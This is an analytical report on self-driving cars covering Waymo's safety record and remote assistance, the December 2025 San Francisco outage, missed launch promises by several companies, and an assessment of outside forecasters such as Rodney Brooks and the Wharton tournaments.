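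Waymo launched without statistical proof about deaths. It relied on other evidence, which it assembles into a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable. In one study, its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This evidence is useful, although Waymo ran the test itself and the crashes came from one place. A forecaster who expected Waymo to wait for statistical proof would have predicted a launch date that was far too late, because the date depended partly on how much other evidence the company and its regulators would accept.

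### What Waymo's record shows

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to the company's published safety data for five metropolitan areas. That is almost exactly the RAND minimum, and driving that far took more than five years of public service.

Waymo compares its crashes with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (about three instead of 58) and 82% fewer with any injury (roughly 180 instead of 1,020). These counts include crashes that were somebody else's fault. In Karpathy's terms, Waymo's cars are about 1.3 nines better than human drivers at avoiding serious crashes and three-quarters of a nine better at avoiding crashes with any injury.

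The size of the improvement depends heavily on the estimated crash rate for human drivers. Waymo's own rate of injury crashes varies fairly little between cities, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human estimate varies from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so the reported reduction is 90% in San Francisco but only 65% in Los Angeles. Waymo raises the human figures to account for injury crashes that people never report to the police, and adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

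Independent researchers have also found that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body that insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Of the four areas studied, Waymo had the higher rate only in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's own figures for Austin, which run to mid-2026, show 84% fewer injury crashes. The two results cover different years and different kinds of crash, so they don't necessarily conflict.

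One objection is that Waymo's cars drive many miles without passengers, when there is nobody inside to hurt. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag went off also fell by 82%, and airbags don't depend on whether anyone is aboard. Another is that the average human driver is an easy standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo agrees that a comparison with sober drivers would be valuable, but nobody knows how many miles sober people drive.

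The data provide much less evidence about deaths. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries and acknowledges that it hasn't driven enough miles to test them separately. Driving 275 million miles without a death would show only that the cars were no worse than people, and any death would raise the mileage required. If the cars' true death rate were 20% below the human rate, Waymo would have to drive about 40 times as far as it has to demonstrate the difference.

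The comparisons also leave out freeways, where Waymo had driven too few miles for a comparison, and the five areas they cover get hardly any snow. The cars keep to urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (Focal News, 2026) reports that California regulators barred Waymo's fleet from the state's freeways in November 2026 after a series of safety incidents. The totals combine many versions of the software, so they cannot establish that the latest version is as safe as the average. They also count only crashes, so they omit incidents such as a car stopping in front of an ambulance and staying there.

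### Remote assistance

A company can open a service before its cars can handle every situation, as long as they recognise most of the ones they can't. Waymo's cars request remote assistance when they are unsure how to proceed, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains.

Suppose a self-driving car handles 99.9% of junctions correctly by itself, and stops to ask for remote help at nine in ten of the others. If the advice is always right, most of the car's remaining failures become delays instead of crashes, and it goes wrong at only one junction in 10,000. Remote assistance has then raised its reliability from 99.9% to 99.99%. If that improvement would otherwise take two years of engineering, the service can open two years earlier.

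The company has to pay for the help, though. Brooks, the roboticist, expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether driverless taxis make money. He describes an app called Honk, through which Waymo pays people about $20 to do small physical jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. If a company needs one more helper for every few cars it adds, its cost per car will not fall much as it grows.

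Remote assistance also makes progress harder to judge from outside. Karpathy, who says he has no inside knowledge of Waymo's system, suspects that more people are involved than passengers realise, and says that "we haven't actually removed the person". Waymo says that a third-party audit found its remote assistance in line with good industry practice, but in March 2026 its representatives declined to tell San Francisco's elected supervisors how many remote operators it had for each car.

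A small team can serve a large fleet only because the cars usually need help at different times. Suppose 1,000 cars share 20 helpers, and each request takes a helper one minute. The helpers can answer 1,200 requests an hour. If each car needs help once every two hours, the fleet makes only 500. But if a citywide problem makes every car need help after each ten minutes of driving, the helpers can't keep up. Each car then gets an answer once every 50 minutes on average, so it drives for ten minutes and stands still for 40. To keep the cars moving, the company would need more than 90 helpers, most of whom would be idle on an ordinary day.

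### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Something similar happened to Waymo on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers in the city, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went out over a wide area.

Waymo's cars were supposed to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. Early in this outage, most cars drove on. Towards evening the cars met more dark junctions, and their growing number of requests overloaded the remote team, The Voice of San Francisco reports. Cars waited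 at junctions for an answer, and some blocked the traffic behind them.

The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But it also stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times, according to Waymo data that city officials cited at a hearing (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). People had to move at least 63 cars by hand. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) says that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo eventually suspended the service and brought its cars back in groups.

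Officials had asked residents to stay at home, and trains and light rail were also disrupted. The cars had crossed dark junctions thousands of times, so the stoppages were not caused by an inability to do so. Brooks, who guesses that about 1,000 Waymo cars were on the road, thinks the company had too few people on duty and had left a testing feature in place after the fleet outgrew it. This precaution made each car safer when the fleet was small, but later allowed the whole fleet to fail at once. Test drives with a handful of cars would not have exposed the problem, however many miles they covered.

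Waymo has since changed the system so it can alert cars to a regional power cut, and they no longer need to request help at every unlit traffic light. This removes the queue of requests, but also a human check when the streets are most chaotic. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, argued that the episode showed a need to regulate how companies use remote operators, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

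The repair also dealt with only one kind of event. On 4 July 2026, traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymo cars in San Francisco's Presidio park, and some ran out of power and needed towing, ABC7 San Francisco reported. In November, several cars got stuck when a storm flooded the streets, and Waymo suspended its service in the city again (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Suspending service is reasonable while most people have another way home. If driverless taxis replaced most private cars, they would have to keep running in many of the conditions in which Waymo now suspends service.

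## What happened to the launch dates promised for self-driving cars?

Most of the famous promises about self-driving cars were made between 2015 and 2019, and most fell due between 2018 and 2022. Ten of the twelve promises in the table missed their dates. Of the other two, one set no deadline and one is not yet due. The slip is the time from the end of the promised period to the first event that fits the promise. "So far" means that no such event had happened by early December 2026.

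| Who and when | Promise | Due | What happened | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Urmson, Google, March 2015 | His son would not need a driving licence | September 2019 | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020 | 1 year for a first service; 7 years so far for the promise itself |
| Baidu, December 2015 | Self-driving vehicles in commercial use | End of 2018 | Paid taxis with no staff inside began in Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022 | Over 3½ years |
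| Ford, August 2016 | A high-volume driverless vehicle for ride-hailing | End of 2021 | Ford gave up in October 2022 | Never launched |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Self-driving cars provide most Lyft rides | September 2021 | People still drive most of them | 5 years so far |
| RethinkX, May 2017 | Driverless fleets carry 95% of US passenger miles | 2030 | Under 0.01% in 2026 | Not yet due |
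| General Motors, November 2017 | Driverless taxis at scale in several dense cities | End of 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in June 2022 and closed its taxi business after December 2024 | 2½ years for a first service; scale never came |
| Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber, January 2018 | Self-driving cars in regular service | July 2019 | Waymo's cars began taking Uber customers in Phoenix in October 2023 | Over 4 years, with another company's cars |
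| Waymo, early 2018 | A driverless service for the public in Phoenix | End of 2018 | It opened in October 2020 | 1 year 9 months |
| Waymo and Jaguar, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 cars, enough for a million trips a day | About 2022 | Waymo had about 4,000 cars of all makes in October 2026 | 4 years so far |
| Waymo and Fiat Chrysler, May 2018 | Up to 62,000 minivans | No date | Waymo retired its minivans in 2023 | Cannot be calculated |
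| Elon Musk, Tesla, April 2019 | Over a million driverless taxis | End of 2020 | Tesla began paid rides without a safety monitor in 2026 | 5 years for a first service; 6 years so far for a million cars |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, July 2025 | Driverless ride-hailing for half the US population | End of 2025 | Tesla served a handful of cities in July 2026 | 11 months so far |

People remember bold promises better than cautious ones, so this list can't show how far off the average forecast was.

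### What the companies said

Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving project before it became Waymo, made his promise in a TED talk. He said his elder son was 11 and would be old enough to drive in four and a half years, then added, "My team and I are committed to making sure that doesn't happen." He was stating an intention and gave no probability, but reporters treated it as a launch date. A year later, at a festival in Austin, he said the cars might take anywhere from three to thirty years to reach people, because they would come first to places with easy roads and good weather. That described what followed much better, although such a wide range was unlikely to be wrong.

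When Baidu, the Chinese search company, set up its self-driving unit, it promised commercial use within three years and mass production within five. In July 2018 it celebrated the hundredth self-driving minibus to leave a factory in Xiamen and called this volume production. By that standard, Baidu reached mass production early. But the minibuses mostly ran at low speed in parks and other enclosed sites, much like the airport shuttles that have counted as Level 4 for decades. Baidu's driverless taxis, which run on ordinary streets, came years later.

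Ford's promise was the easiest to check. The company said it would have a "high-volume" Level 4 vehicle, with no steering wheel or pedals, "in commercial operation in 2021" in a ride-hailing or ride-sharing service. In April 2019 its chief executive, Jim Hackett, admitted that the company had expected self-driving vehicles to arrive too soon. A year later Ford postponed the launch to 2022, but it never took place.

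GM told investors in November 2017 to expect a "commercial launch at scale" in 2019. Its self-driving subsidiary, Cruise, postponed that launch in July 2019, and when it finally began charging passengers in San Francisco, it had about 30 cars, which ran only at night. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. It then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over to make the safe stop that Level 4 requires. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, and the service never recovered.

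Khosrowshahi, Uber's chief executive, gave his 18-month estimate at Davos and said he meant a real service, not a test. Less than two months later, an Uber test car with a safety driver aboard killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In December 2020, Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, which Urmson had co-founded after leaving Google.

Waymo came closest to meeting its own launch date. It opened a paid taxi service in Phoenix in December 2018, but the cars had safety drivers, so this report still counts the service as a pilot. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public 22 months later.

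Waymo's minivan and Jaguar agreements were not strictly forecasts, and they were weak evidence of a launch date because they committed the company to very little. An agreement to buy "up to 62,000" vehicles sets only a maximum, so Waymo could comply without buying any. Outsiders nevertheless took the orders as a sign that a huge service was near.

### Musk's dates

Musk has given so many dates that one can see how his forecasts changed over time. The table gives a sample.

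| When he spoke | What he expected | Time he allowed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | A car whose owner can sleep until it arrives | About nine years |
| December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" | Two years |
| June 2016 | Complete autonomy | Less than two years |
| November 2018 | Full self-driving | About a year |
| January 2021 | A car that drives itself more reliably than a person | Less than a year |
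| May 2023 | Full autonomy | Less than eight months |
| July 2025 | Unsupervised driving in customers' own cars, in some places | Less than six months |

The time remaining in these estimates fell steeply at first and then stayed at a year or less from 2018 to 2025. If the estimates had tracked real progress, it would have fallen by roughly a year each year. His earliest forecast was the most cautious, but even that was too optimistic, since nobody could sleep at the wheel of a Tesla in 2023. Tesla has now moved the date again and expects unsupervised driving in customers' cars in 2027, according to *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026).

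Musk made the best-known statement at an investor event in April 2019: "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road". He was counting cars that customers would already own, which a software update was supposed to turn into taxis. A million sounded attainable because Tesla would not have to build a separate fleet, but the forecast depended on that software and on the computers already in the cars. In January 2025 Musk acknowledged that Tesla would need to replace the computer it had introduced in 2019, known as HW3, for customers who had bought the self-driving package. A question about those upgrades was among the most popular with shareholders in October 2026, and Lambert reports that Tesla skipped it.

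Ten days after the 2019 event, Tesla began raising more than $2 billion. We would expect a company about to raise money to promise a launch date that is too early, though the timing doesn't prove that Musk chose his date to attract money.

Musk often hedged his forecasts. He mentioned regulators, and in July 2023 he said he had been wrong before and might be wrong again. In September 2024 a US judge dismissed a lawsuit by Tesla investors and accepted the company's argument that such statements were "corporate puffery", meaning vague optimism. Musk's forecasts were much more accurate when they looked only a few weeks ahead. In June 2025 he said Tesla would tentatively open a taxi service in Austin on 22 June and that a car would drive itself from the factory to a buyer on 28 June, and Tesla met both dates.

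However, he had promised "unsupervised" driving for Austin, and Tesla met its date by launching cars with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop them. By July 2026, paying customers had travelled 2.5 million miles in Tesla's taxis, but only 380,000 of those miles were without a monitor in the car, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla’s once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026).

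### RethinkX and the 95% forecast

In *Rethinking Transportation 2020–2030* (2017), James Arbib and Tony Seba of the think tank RethinkX forecast that on-demand driverless electric cars would account for 95% of American passenger miles by 2030, "within 10 years of regulatory approval". They expected a ride to cost a quarter to a tenth as much per mile as buying a new car, because the cars would be electric, shared, in use most of the day and without a paid driver. They therefore expected people to switch as soon as they could, and most to stop owning cars.

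Americans drive a little over 3 trillion miles a year. Waymo had driven more than 220 million driverless miles in total by the end of March 2026, BNN Bloomberg reports, and about 271 million by the end of June, which suggests a pace of around 200 million a year. That is about one in every 16,000 miles Americans drive, including Waymo's miles with nobody aboard. For driverless cars to reach 95% of miles by the end of 2030, their mileage would have to double every three and a half months for four years. Waymo's California rides grew by 50% in the year to September 2026. At that rate, they double about every 20 months.

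The forecast may have more time to come true, because its ten years start with approval, which came in stages. California didn't let Waymo charge for driverless rides at all hours across San Francisco until August 2023. Counting from then would move the deadline to 2033, but three more years would make little difference at the present rate.

The assumption about cost has also failed so far. In 2025 Obi, an app that compares taxi fares, found that an average Waymo ride in San Francisco cost about $20, compared with $14 to $16 for Uber and Lyft. Waymo may be able to charge more because people like its cars, so we can't tell from its fares what the rides will eventually cost. But the rapid switch that RethinkX described depends on very cheap rides, which are not yet available to passengers.

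### Where the money went

The figure of $100 billion by 2021 comes from the consultancy McKinsey, which adds up disclosed deals such as funding rounds and acquisitions. These totals are a poor measure of engineering effort because they omit internal spending, such as the $1.1 billion Google spent on its project from 2009 to 2015 and what carmakers pay their own engineers. Some deals also involve less cash than their announced value. Volkswagen announced in 2019 that it would put $2.6 billion into Argo AI, the company developing Ford's system, but $1.6 billion of that was the value of a Volkswagen subsidiary that it handed over.

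Much of the investment in self-driving cars came after companies had promised launch dates. Ford announced its 2021 date in August 2016 and committed $1 billion to Argo, a self-driving car company, six months later, so the investment was not independent evidence that Ford would meet the date.

Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding Argo in October 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Jim Farley, by then Ford's chief executive, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off and that Ford would not necessarily have to create the technology itself. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by December 2024, when it stopped funding the taxi business. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

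By late 2024 Waymo had raised a little over $11 billion, much of it from its owner, Alphabet. GM spent about as much on Cruise, though Alphabet had also paid for Waymo's earlier work. Cruise closed while Waymo was about to triple its business, so the amount of money evidently did not decide the result. Waymo did have more time, since Google started in 2009 and Cruise in 2013, and it never lost its permits because of an accident.

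Waymo has since become much more expensive. It raised $16 billion in February 2026, at a valuation of $126 billion, and borrowed another $5 billion in October (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's accounts separately, but the division that contains it lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, compared with a loss of $1.43 billion a year earlier. That division also includes other businesses, such as an internet provider. If Waymo accounted for the entire loss and gave about 6.5 million rides that quarter, it lost around $315 per ride. Most of that would be the cost of development and expansion, not of the ride itself.

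The loan provides different evidence from the share sale because a lender earns only interest and so cares mainly about being repaid. The lenders charged 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark rate, according to Bloomberg figures in Dina (2026), *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*. That premium would cover a default risk of about 5% a year if they expected to recover nothing after a default. But they may have been relying on Alphabet to rescue Waymo, in which case the premium is weak evidence about driverless taxis.

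### The position at the end of 2026

Waymo runs driverless rides in 15 American metropolitan areas, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It gave more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026 and about 500,000 by June. At the start of September, San Francisco had over 1,200 cars, Los Angeles over 900 and Phoenix over 500, according to Bloomberg estimates cited by Herger (2026) in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*. Those three areas had about two-thirds of the fleet. Dallas had about 100 cars, and Denver and San Antonio had a few dozen each.

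California publishes the best figures, because companies there must report to the state's Public Utilities Commission. Hubbard finds that Waymo gave 4.08 million rides in the state in the third quarter, 3% fewer than in the second, while its cars drove 18% more miles. The share of miles with no rider aboard rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. Waymo may have added cars faster than customers, or it may have been preparing new areas. It also took its cars off freeways from May until late July, which could have left them farther from their next passengers. The September record suggests that demand recovered, but one month of data isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

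The same figures help show how often Waymo's cars need people, which the company has been reluctant to say. Its remote team helped stopped cars 161,824 times in the quarter, or about once every 206 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, but two quarters are too few to establish a trend.

Waymo's cars have also lost part of their operating domain. California banned them from freeways in November after incidents that included three cars entering a construction zone on a closed stretch of Route 101. Waymo then suspended freeway driving everywhere. Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026) reports that the company had recalled thousands of cars in June for a software change meant to keep them out of construction zones. Nobody was hurt in the California incidents, but the recall had not fully solved a problem that Waymo knew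 about and had a strong reason to fix.

Waymo's current promises are as ambitious as its old ones. In February it said the new money would help it expand to more than 20 more cities during 2026, including London and Tokyo. It served six American metropolitan areas then and had added nine by November. The company reportedly wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*), and it had about 4,000 in late October, scarcely more than in June. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) gives the target for the end of 2027 as 20,000, the number of Jaguars Waymo once expected to have by about 2022.

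Tesla is far behind Waymo, whose cars drive nearly 2 million miles in about four days, but it is growing quickly. In August its Austin cars appeared to be working without monitors (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). According to a Chinese report on its quarterly results (苏, 2026, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*), Tesla began using the Cybercab, a two-seat car designed as a taxi, on 3 September, and by the end of that month its cars had driven nearly 2 million miles in total without anyone supervising from inside.

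Zoox, which Amazon bought in 2020, opened a driverless service to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025, using a vehicle with no steering wheel. The service began as a pilot with free rides because American safety rules were written for vehicles with manual controls, and Zoox needed an exemption before it could charge.

The Chinese companies are Waymo's closest peers. Baidu reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, when Waymo's total was comparable. Pony.ai, which operates in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen, said in November 2025 that its newest cars were covering their costs in Guangzhou. That calculation excludes research and head-office spending, so the company was not necessarily profitable, but Waymo has not made as strong a claim.

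Driverless trucks started later. When Aurora went public through a SPAC merger in 2021, it planned to launch them in late 2023. It moved the date to the end of 2024 and then to April 2025, and began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston with an empty cab around the start of May 2025. Within weeks, the truck's manufacturer asked for a person in the driver's seat because some parts were prototypes. Aurora agreed but maintained that the system did not need one. Whether the launch counts as commercial deployment depends on whether that person drove in place of the system or only sat there. Aurora had already shown it could run the route without anyone in the cab.

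Nobody sells a private car that can drive itself everywhere, which is what many people in 2015 imagined a self-driving car would be. About 1.74 million people subscribe to Tesla's driving software, but they have to watch the road. No company has shown that its driverless taxi business as a whole makes a profit, so Farley's 2022 comment has held up for four years.

### How late the cars were at each stage

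Waymo opened the first paid driverless service less than two years after the earliest dates in the table, and more than a year before Ford's deadline. If Ford had predicted that some company would be running a driverless taxi service in 2021, it would have been right. Having many competitors made an early success more likely, as optimists had argued, but this did little to help anyone who had relied on a particular company.

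The delays look worse as a proportion of the time each speaker had allowed. Measured from the day of the promise, a first service took 1.2 times as long as Urmson's schedule implied, 2.2 times as long as Baidu and GM had said, more than three times as long as Waymo had said, and nearly four times as long as Uber had said. These ratios leave out Ford, which never launched, so they understate how far off the promises were as a group. They also show that a short deadline from a company close to launch was not especially reliable.

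Large-scale deployment of self-driving cars is at least five years overdue by the dates GM, Ford and Lyft gave. Ford and GM have dropped their promises, and Uber now offers other companies' cars. Tesla, which promised a million converted taxis, has a small fleet in a few cities and a new model built for the purpose. Baidu and Tesla each met a deadline, but with something narrower than they had seemed to promise.

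One can read this record as a failed forecast. The companies chose the dates and knew more than anyone about their own progress, but were still wrong by years. Two of them spent well over $12 billion on services that no longer exist. A city that had planned its parking or bus routes around those dates would have wasted a lot of money. On this reading, the taxis in Phoenix don't fulfill the promises, because hardly anyone in 2016 promised a service in part of one city.

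Self-driving cars can also be read as a success that came late. When Argo closed in 2022, many commentators concluded that the technology was going nowhere. In 2025, Waymo gave 15 million rides, more than three times as many as in 2024. The withdrawals of Ford and GM were much better evidence about those companies than about driverless taxis. Anyone who relied on investment as a signal would have been too optimistic in 2017 and too pessimistic in 2022.

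Companies missed the launch dates they promised, but the second reading is right that the cars would work, at least as taxis in the cities where they now operate. It is too early to say whether it is also right about scale. If Waymo has 20,000 cars at the end of 2027, it will have reached its Jaguar target about five years late, and it will still have to show that a fleet of that size can pay for itself.

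## Did independent forecasters do better on self-driving cars?

The people who promised driverless cars usually benefited from naming an early date. Outsiders had less incentive to be optimistic, although they couldn't see the companies' test results. A few published forecasts precise enough to check.

### Rodney Brooks's predictions

On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and human spaceflight. He has graded them every January since, without changing the original wording, and plans to continue until 2050. For most events he gave a "no earlier than" year, and for a few he also gave a "by" year. He marked some "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050.

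Brooks reasoned mainly from how quickly companies can deploy a complicated machine once it works. He divided driverless taxis into steps, such as a first service with fixed stops and a service in 50 cities, and considered what each would need in practice. Fixed stops, for instance, would have to be marked and reserved like bus stops. His example of very fast deployment is SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose total number of launches grew by 38% a year for eight years. He admits he did not foresee this growth.

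| What Brooks predicted for the United States | No earlier than | Position in late 2026, or at the latest available date |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis with fixed stops in a major city, limited by weather and time of day | 2021 | Has not happened, according to Brooks, because people help the cars remotely |
| A similar service in 10 major cities, using cars that people drive at other times | 2025 | Waymo serves 15 metropolitan areas, but nobody uses its cars privately |
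| A similar service in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Not yet |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within part of a major city | 2032 | Waymo offered something very like it in San Francisco by 2024 |
| A freeway lane where driverless cars travel fast and close together | 2024 | No plans for one in January 2024 |
| A major city bans parking and human drivers from a sizeable area | 2027 (and by 2031) | Not yet due |
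| Electric cars make up 30% of new car sales | 2027 | 10.5% in the third quarter of 2025 |

In January 2026 Brooks wrote that his predictions about cars, robots and rockets had "held up pretty well, though overall I was a little too optimistic". Many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic.

Strictly speaking, a "no earlier than" prediction can't be too optimistic, because "no earlier than 2027" remains true if the event happens in 2060 or never. Brooks holds himself to a higher standard by treating the year as a rough estimate, so he says he was "way too optimistic" about electric cars. This matters because anyone can be right about "no earlier than" predictions by choosing distant years. Brooks gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for him.

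Brooks's 50-city prediction now looks less likely to hold. In January 2026 he pointed out that Waymo was in five cities and had promised five more that year, so it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. But Waymo reached 15 metropolitan areas by November, about triple its January count, and would now have to slightly more than triple again. Counting individual cities instead of metropolitan areas would raise its total further, because Mesa and Chandler, both in the Phoenix area, are among the 100 biggest cities. Brooks also wrote that Tesla was years away from any realistic deployment of its purpose-built taxi, but Tesla started using the first of them eight months later.

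### Whether remote assistance should count

The most important dispute about Brooks's scorecard concerns his prediction for self-driving taxis that pick up and drop off passengers anywhere. He accepts that Waymo has a service that "looks and feels like this", eight years before the date he predicted, but he doesn't mark the prediction as wrong, because people in a control centre help the cars. Since January 2025 he has put such cases under "hemming and hawing", his category for achievements that look like what he predicted but rely on people the companies say little about.

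One can object that this is too strict, since SAE's standard counts a car as automated if a remote person only advises it. Brooks also didn't mention remote help in his 2018 entry. He described what the passenger would get and compared it with what Uber and Lyft already offered. If forecasters can add a condition about remote help after the event, they can avoid ever being wrong.

Brooks replies that in 2018 people expected a car that would need no human input once it had its destination. The economic case for driverless taxis also depended on removing the cost of labour, and a control centre adds some of that cost back. Companies have seldom disclosed how much help their cars need. After Cruise admitted that people intervened a few per cent of the time, Brooks decided to assume the same of Waymo unless it clearly said otherwise.

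In November 2025, outside Brooks's house, an empty Waymo car tried to squeeze past a delivery truck with a nine-foot load sticking out of the back. Brooks stood in the car's way three times before it turned round, and he thinks a remote worker finally directed it.

His rule makes sense for a forecast about costs or profits, but it works badly for one about whether people can hire a car with nobody in the driver's seat, which they can. Cars also seem to need help less often than he believed. He wrote that they were thought to need it every few miles, but California's figures put it at about once every 206 miles, at least for cars that had stopped.

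Without the remote-assistance rule, Brooks's record on taxis is mixed. Waymo opened its Phoenix service in October 2020, less than three months before his earliest date for a simple service, but his date for a more flexible service was at least eight years too late.

### The Wharton tournaments

Brooks is one person, and his results may reflect luck. In 2016 researchers at the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, began collecting forecasts from a crowd. They worked with Good Judgment, a company that runs forecasting tournaments based on the research of the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Anyone could join through a public website, give a probability and revise it as often as they liked.

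The first tournament ran from April 2016 to the end of the year. *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge* (Kapoor and MacDuffie, 2017) reports that 1,530 people made more than 9,500 forecasts on 13 questions, nine about electric cars and four about self-driving. The organisers had to cancel one of the electric car questions when a government department changed how it counted.

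Three of the four self-driving questions had outcomes that the researchers considered signs of progress. A US state passed a law allowing the cars on public roads, Tesla released a software update before November, and no Uber self-driving car had an accident with a member of the public aboard. On the fourth question, Google did not announce public testing before 2017, but did so in April 2017.

The crowd's worst error was about whether electric car sales in China would reach 500,000 in 2016, up from about 331,000 the year before. Until mid-September the crowd put the chance at around 80%. It had lowered that to 7% by the end of the year, but China sold 507,000.

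The 7% forecast has a Brier score of 0.86, compared with 0.04 for the earlier 80%. The forecasters had worked hard on the question, extrapolating from monthly sales reports and following a scandal over false subsidy claims. They missed a late surge in government purchases and underestimated how strongly the state was pushing electric cars. They were also overconfident, since someone who expected sales of 480,000, with a standard error of 10%, should have put the chance of reaching 500,000 at about one in three.

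Most participants were not very accurate. Good Judgment uses the doubled version of the Brier score, in which answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. The top-ranked forecaster in 2016 scored 0.411, while the median score on the same questions was 0.617, worse than answering 50% every time.

The second tournament ran from July 2017 to August 2018 and drew almost 12,000 forecasts from nearly 1,600 people on 17 questions. *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge*, by Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde, reports that the crowd began with an optimistic consensus on six of the eight self-driving questions. The crowd became pessimistic on five of those six, gradually on four and abruptly on one.

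| Self-driving question | The crowd's early view | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Will Uber settle or lose Waymo's trade secrets case before July 2018? | About 75% yes | Yes, settled in February |
| Will a new US law exempt more self-driving cars from safety standards before 2018? | About 30% yes | No |
| How many copies of Baidu's open driving software will developers have made by the end of March 2018? | Split between under 1,750, 1,750–2,000 and 2,001–3,000 | 2,001–3,000 |
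| Will Waymo launch a driverless service open to the public before July 2018? | About 75% yes | Yes, according to the organisers |
| Will General Motors test a self-driving car in New York City before April 2018? | About 70% yes | No |
| How many self-driving accidents will companies report to California in the first half of 2018? | Fewer than 10, at up to 90% | 26 |
| Will Audi sell or lease a car with its Level 3 traffic jam system before 20 July 2018? | Near zero | No |
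| How many manufacturers will have permits for driverless testing in California by July 2018? | One to three, at about 70% | None |

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the crowd performed "quite well", because its view agreed with the outcome before the deadline on 15 of the 17 questions. This test is generous, since almost anyone can see the answer when a deadline is a week away and nothing has happened. A company making plans needs to know months ahead, and in the early months the crowd was too optimistic about GM's tests, California's permits and the number of accidents.

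The electric car questions followed a similar pattern. Early on, the crowd gave a nearly 90% chance that Tesla would deliver between 50,000 and 200,000 Model 3 cars by July 2018, but it delivered 28,394. In April the organisers added a second question with narrower ranges. Forecasters mostly chose 36,000 to 43,000 because they relied on a news agency's estimate of how many cars Tesla was producing, although the question was about deliveries.

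A yes-or-no result can make a forecast look worse than it was. The crowd initially gave a high probability to Tesla announcing a Chinese factory before July 2018. The organisers recorded a "no", but Tesla announced it on 10 July, days after the deadline.

### How the Waymo question resolved "yes"

Of the questions in either tournament, the one about Waymo's public service came closest to the commercial deployment of driverless cars. It followed an announcement by Waymo (2017) that it would invite members of the public to ride in its fully self-driving cars "over the next few months". The crowd's forecast began at about 75% on 17 November 2017, fell to 25% in January and then settled at 15%. Almost all forecasters were either above 80% or strongly sceptical, so the 15% combined the views of two confident, opposing groups. The sceptics cited legal liability and public distrust as well as the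 technology.

The organisers resolved the question as "yes" on 13 March 2018. They relied on news reports, including *Waymo Early Riders Can Hail Actual Driverless Minivans Now* (Korosec, 2018), that a small group of selected "early riders" was travelling around the Phoenix suburbs with nobody behind the wheel. According to GearBrain, a Waymo employee and a camera operator were on board for the rides in the company's video.

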